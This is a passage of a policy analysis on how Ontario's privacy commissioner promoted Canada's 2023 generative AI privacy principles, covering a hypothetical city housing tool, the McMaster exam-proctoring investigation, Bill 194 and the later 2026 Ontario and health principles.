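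The summaries have a reasonable legal basis. The city collected the applications to assess them, and summarizing them for a caseworker serves the same purpose. The suggested priorities are much harder to justify. The council's rules already give points for homelessness, medical need and danger at home, and a caseworker with a spreadsheet can add them up and explain the total to anyone who asks. *Cash Converters* requires the city to achieve its purpose another way if it can. Port Ellery might argue, following the reasoning in *McMaster*, that its chosen tool can't work without the data, but this wouldn't satisfy Principle 3. The city should drop the suggested priorities and consider only the summaries.

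The city then needs evidence that the summaries are good enough. Staff could remove identifying details from 200 closed applications, then compare the tool's summaries with those of experienced caseworkers. If the tool leaves out a fact that would have changed the applicant's points in nine cases, and the caseworkers do so in only three, the city should not go ahead, because it would save staff time but give more applicants the wrong points.

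The tool could do well overall and still discriminate. If its errors fall mostly on people who wrote in a second language or described a psychiatric illness, the city should not launch it until it has fixed the problem. The city might miss this pattern with only 200 applications, so it should test extra ones from those groups.

Port Ellery's contract should forbid the supplier to train on applicants' information and require it to disclose known failures. If the supplier insists on using prompts to improve its model, the city should choose another, since people applying for housing wouldn't expect their information to be used that way. Removing names from prompts helps, but a letter describing one family's circumstances may still identify them, so the city should keep treating it as personal information.

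Because the launch falls after 1 January 2027, Port Ellery should complete a privacy impact assessment before it, and an algorithmic impact assessment to cover bias. The city should rewrite its application form to say how it uses the tool and how to ask for a human review, and write to the people already on the list. It should keep each summary in the applicant's file, with the prompt and any corrections by staff. If a summary wrongly says that a woman lost her last apartment for damaging it, she can ask to see the summary and request a correction. Once the city makes the correction, she can also require the city to tell any landlord who received the false information in the year before she requested the correction.

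Finally, a caseworker who reads only the summary can't see what it left out, so they should read the original application before refusing an applicant or placing them lower on the list. That could mean reading most of the applications in full. If so, the tool may save so little time that the city can no longer show a need for it and should drop the plan.

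## How did the commissioner promote and use the principles in Ontario?

The IPC had no power to make anyone follow the 2023 Principles, so it relied on persuasion. During 2024, Kosseim and her staff mentioned the principles in speeches, an annual report and an investigation. These mentions were usually only a few sentences long, and often supported a demand for binding provincial rules. From mid-2024, the IPC relied more on a different list of six principles, which it put forward in its advice on an Ontario bill.

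### Speeches, talks and an annual report

The principles reached their first large audience on 24 January 2024, seven weeks after the launch, at the IPC's Privacy Day event on AI in the public sector. More than 2,000 people attended in person or online. The guests included Toronto's city clerk and the chief executive of Ontario Health, whose organizations might well buy AI tools. In her keynote, *Modern Government* (2024), Kosseim said that the 2023 Principles should help organizations build privacy into generative AI from the design stage and reduce the risks to vulnerable groups. She spent more time arguing that Ontario needed its own binding rules, and she didn't go through the nine principles or explain what a public body should do differently.

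The IPC submitted its 2023 annual report, *Beyond Imagination* (2024), to the Speaker of the legislature on 5 June. In her opening message, Kosseim described the 2023 Principles as practical guidance, and the IPC gave them a short section in the report. That section presented them as the national stage of a campaign that began in Ontario with the May 2023 statement and then went international, although the Global Privacy Assembly had adopted its resolution on generative AI two months before the Principles came out.

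In *Integrating AI for Enhanced Citizen Experience* (2024), a talk to public servants at a trade show on 10 September, Kosseim mentioned the 2023 Principles in one sentence and invited any institution planning a novel use of AI to consult her office first. She also announced a rule that had taken effect the day before. Anyone who used AI to prepare a submission in a freedom-of-information appeal now had to tell the IPC, name the type of AI, explain how they used it and certify that they had checked any legal references it produced. Kosseim did not connect this rule to the 2023 Principles, although it applies similar ideas about openness and accuracy. The IPC could impose the rule because it controls its own procedure.

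Three weeks later, in *Balancing AI innovation with privacy in today’s digital world* (2024), Kosseim told Ontario's privacy lawyers that the 2023 Principles aimed at "ultra transparency". She said people should know when they are dealing with AI or when a generative tool has created what they are seeing. She left out the "significant impact" condition on labelling, which she had included in January.

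The most complete presentation of the principles came from Javier Ruiz-Soler, a technology advisor at the IPC, who spoke to education researchers on 1 November 2024. One slide in his talk, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed all nine principles by name and linked to the OPC's copy. The slide did not explain them, though he may have done so aloud. He gave more concrete advice about schools, noting that if a teacher uses ChatGPT for work, it becomes an institutional tool, even if the school never set up a program for it. By that reasoning, a school board could be an "organization using generative AI" under the 2023 Principles without having decided to use it.

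By 2025 the IPC was giving the 2023 Principles less prominence than the newer six principles. Nicole Minutti, a health policy advisor at the IPC, based *AI in Ontario’s Health Sector* (2025), a talk for fellows studying AI, on the six and put the 2023 Principles in the reading list. On 27 May, in *Privacy and the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2025), Kosseim told privacy officers that the six were consistent with the 2023 Principles, which she said the regulators had issued to advocate for "clear and binding guardrails". This somewhat reinterpreted the 2023 document, which mentions strong guardrails in its introduction but mostly explains how to apply existing privacy principles.

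### The McMaster investigation

The IPC cited the 2023 Principles in a case less than three months after their launch. The case had begun in January 2021, when a student complained about McMaster University's exam software. The student didn't want the university to know who had complained, so the IPC opened a file in its own name.

McMaster used two programs from Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the web or opening other files during an exam. Respondus Monitor records them through their webcams, uses AI to analyze their faces, posture, gaze and speech, and flags possible cheating for the instructor. The software classifies behaviour rather than creating new content, so it isn't generative AI. Citing the principles was still reasonable, because the regulators had noted in 2023 that many of the same considerations apply to other kinds of AI.

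Kosseim accepted that McMaster could collect the information. However, in the report of 28 February 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that the university had broken FIPPA or its regulations in three ways:

- **Notice.** Students had to search several web pages to learn all the purposes for which McMaster collected their information.
- **Use.** Respondus took random samples of the recordings to improve its product, and could share them with outside researchers, without the students' consent. McMaster called the data anonymized, but Kosseim found that a recording of a student is personal information even without a name attached.
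- **Contract.** The signed licence dealt mostly with LockDown Browser and fees. McMaster had no separate agreement for Monitor, so the company's standard terms applied, and these allowed the sampling.

Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California to improve its products, so it could apparently exempt Ontario too. Kosseim recommended that McMaster get a written promise of such an exemption, and stop using Monitor if the company didn't promptly give one. She also wanted Respondus to delete the university's data at least once a year.

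After seeing a draft, McMaster University disputed one point, replying that it could choose online proctoring for administrative efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim wrote that this troubled her and that FIPPA's necessity test still applied.

She then turned to AI in a separate part of the report. No law or binding policy specifically governed AI in Ontario's public sector, she acknowledged, but she recommended further protections anyway. In paragraph 135 she wrote that she and her counterparts across Canada had called for strong guardrails, and cited the 2023 Principles in a footnote. She recommended that McMaster:

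- complete an algorithmic impact assessment as well as a privacy impact assessment;
- consult its students, particularly those from vulnerable or historically marginalized groups;
- let students choose an in-person exam instead of online proctoring;
- give students an informal way to challenge a flag before any formal misconduct process;
- look more closely at how Respondus developed the software, to ensure that it obtained its training data lawfully;
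- forbid Respondus to train algorithms on students' information without their consent;
- keep watching for misuse and biased results, and require Respondus to do the same.

Kosseim used the 2023 Principles only to show that Canada's regulators agreed on the need for guardrails. She didn't tie any recommendation to a particular principle, although several match, including those on algorithmic assessments and lawful training data. Letting students choose an in-person exam went further than the human review the regulators had asked for, since students could avoid the software altogether. McMaster already provided human proctors over Zoom for students with registered accommodations (34 in 2020–21 and 32 the year after). Kosseim wanted an alternative for everyone, partly because some research suggested that such software flags people with darker skin more often.

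Kosseim wrote in a blog post, *AI on campus*, that under current law "issuing recommendations is all I could do", and that having to rely on an institution's goodwill was "simply not adequate". She used the case to press the government again for stronger privacy laws and a binding AI framework.

According to a note added to Kosseim's report, McMaster had implemented the recommendations to the IPC's satisfaction by 1 November 2024, and the office closed the file. This weakens her complaint a little, because she got what she asked for without an order. But McMaster was cooperative and faced a public report, and another institution might have refused.

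### Bill 194 and the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act

In May 2024 the Ontario government introduced Bill 194, which proposed to regulate AI in the public sector. The IPC wanted the legislature to write basic principles into the statute itself. In its submission, it recommended that public bodies develop and use only AI that is valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, transparent, accountable and human rights affirming.

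The requirement that AI be valid and reliable was the main addition to the five qualities in the May 2023 statement. The IPC did not ask the legislature to enact the nine principles. It probably saw less need to because they mostly concern personal information, which FIPPA already covers, while the bill dealt with AI systems in general.

The IPC also asked for independent oversight, a list of no-go zones, and stricter duties where AI could do more harm. Its main objection was that the bill left nearly everything to regulations. In a blog post quoted in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024), Kosseim argued that the government would be making the critical rules for its own institutions. Regulations are easier to update as technology changes, which is a fair reason to use them for technical standards. It is a weaker reason to leave a principle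 such as accountability out of the bill, since that principle should hold for any system.

The bill became law on 25 November 2024 and created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA). The law firm Fasken, which Singh cites, found that the only significant amendment since the bill's introduction excluded the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public sector entity. Kosseim said in May 2025 that the legislature had adopted none of the IPC's recommendations and called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell".

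Under EDSTA, the government may make regulations that require public bodies to tell the public about their AI systems, set up an accountability framework, manage risks and have a person oversee the system. It may also restrict or prohibit certain uses. Minutti gave 29 January 2025 as the date EDSTA came into force, without distinguishing the AI provisions from those on cyber security. Even after that date, a city or university had no specific duties without the regulations, which were still undefined in May 2025. Eight months later, Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence* still described the government's official AI framework as a years-long effort.

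The government adopted the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive for its own ministries and agencies. Kosseim said the directive's principles "borrow heavily" from the IPC's recommendations. She also said they mirror the federal government's AI strategy, so it is hard to tell how much of the directive came from her office. She kept asking for binding regulations that would also cover municipalities and the broader public sector.

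### The six Ontario principles of 2026

On 21 January 2026 the IPC and the OHRC turned the six recommendations into a joint document, *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2026 Ontario principles). It covers every kind of AI, from chatbots to spam filters, and every stage from design to decommissioning. The two bodies traced the work to their May 2023 statement in a letter to the head of Ontario's public service, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, and the OHRC did the same in its news release, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026).

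The endnotes cite European, G7, OECD, federal and provincial documents, but not the 2023 Principles. However, the definition of a "provider" closely follows the 2023 definition, so the earlier text was evidently available during drafting.

| 2026 Ontario principle | Closest match in the 2023 Principles | Main difference in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy; the reliability check under necessity | Systems must meet independent testing standards |
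| Safe | Safeguards, in part | Covers health, economic security and the environment; institutions should turn off unsafe systems |
| Privacy protective | Authority, purposes, access, limits and safeguards | People can opt out of high-risk automated decisions |
| Human rights affirming | The introductory passage on vulnerable groups | Becomes a full principle, based on Ontario's Human Rights Code and the Charter |
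| Transparent | Openness; explainability under accountability | Institutions must identify any AI-generated information they present to people |
| Accountable | Accountability | A named person can pause a system; whistleblowers have protection |

Some of these additions are similar to earlier IPC positions. In 2021, the IPC had asked for a whistleblower channel, and the right to opt out resembles what Kosseim recommended to McMaster. The duty to identify AI-generated information omits the "significant impact" condition, much as she had in her speech to the lawyers.

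The shorter 2026 Ontario list also omits no-go zones, although the IPC had wanted them in Bill 194. It limits personal information to what the intended purpose requires, but it doesn't repeat the 2023 test of whether the tool itself is necessary. That test would have helped most in a case like McMaster's. Institutions therefore have reason to read both documents.

The IPC and the OHRC also acknowledge in an endnote that AI is hard to reconcile with traditional privacy rules. AI systems routinely need large and varied data sets, which conflicts with the principle of limiting collection. A model may also keep what it learned after its developer deletes the training data. The two bodies still require compliance with privacy law but offer no full solution to either problem.

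According to Torys' *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026), the new principles don't necessarily add legal obligations. But the IPC and the OHRC said the principles would "ground" their assessment of how organizations adopt AI, so a public body under investigation can expect questions based on the six principles.

### The 2026 health resolution

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (the 2026 health resolution) combines the two lists. Canada's privacy regulators adopted it at their annual meeting in Ottawa on 15 September 2026. It covers diagnostic tools as well as generative ones, such as chatbots and AI scribes, which write up a doctor's conversation with a patient.

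The regulators cited the 2023 Principles as one of their joint resolutions and listed the 2026 Ontario principles among recent guidance from individual provinces. They organized their own demands around six principles with the same names as Ontario's. They call these the "six core principles" in their news release of 29 October, *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026).

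Much of the detail still resembles the 2023 text. The FPT Privacy Regulators want developers to use de-identified or synthetic data wherever possible, know where their training data came from, and make sure it is lawful. Patients and health providers should be able to challenge what a system produces. Developers should make the most protective privacy settings the default and avoid designs that manipulate people into giving up their privacy.

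The larger change is that in 2026 the regulators urged governments to review, amend or adopt legislation so that AI in health meets the six principles, whereas in 2023 they had relied on existing law. They also urged governments to legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health to have an effective governance framework. These requests are close to what the IPC had failed to get from Bill 194, though they cover only health.

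### Did Ontario institutions take up the 2023 Principles?

There is little evidence that the 2023 Principles changed practice at Ontario institutions. The clearest case is McMaster, which changed its practice after an IPC report that cited the Principles, but Kosseim's recommendations did not depend on them. She linked the provincial directive to her office's advice on Bill 194, not to the Principles.

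Kosseim had opportunities in her speeches to name an organization that had adopted the 2023 Principles. In September 2024, she told public servants about the provincial government's internal chatbot, which had handled almost 100,000 exchanges in a year, and about one that answers residents' questions in the town of Innisfil. She didn't say whether anyone had checked either chatbot against the Principles.

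Public bodies may still have used the principles without reporting it, since they had no duty to do so. A privacy officer who worked through the nine principles before approving a chatbot, for example, might have recorded this only in an internal assessment. Since July 2025 the IPC has been able to request such assessments from provincial institutions, so it could check them for signs that the 2023 Principles had influenced decisions.
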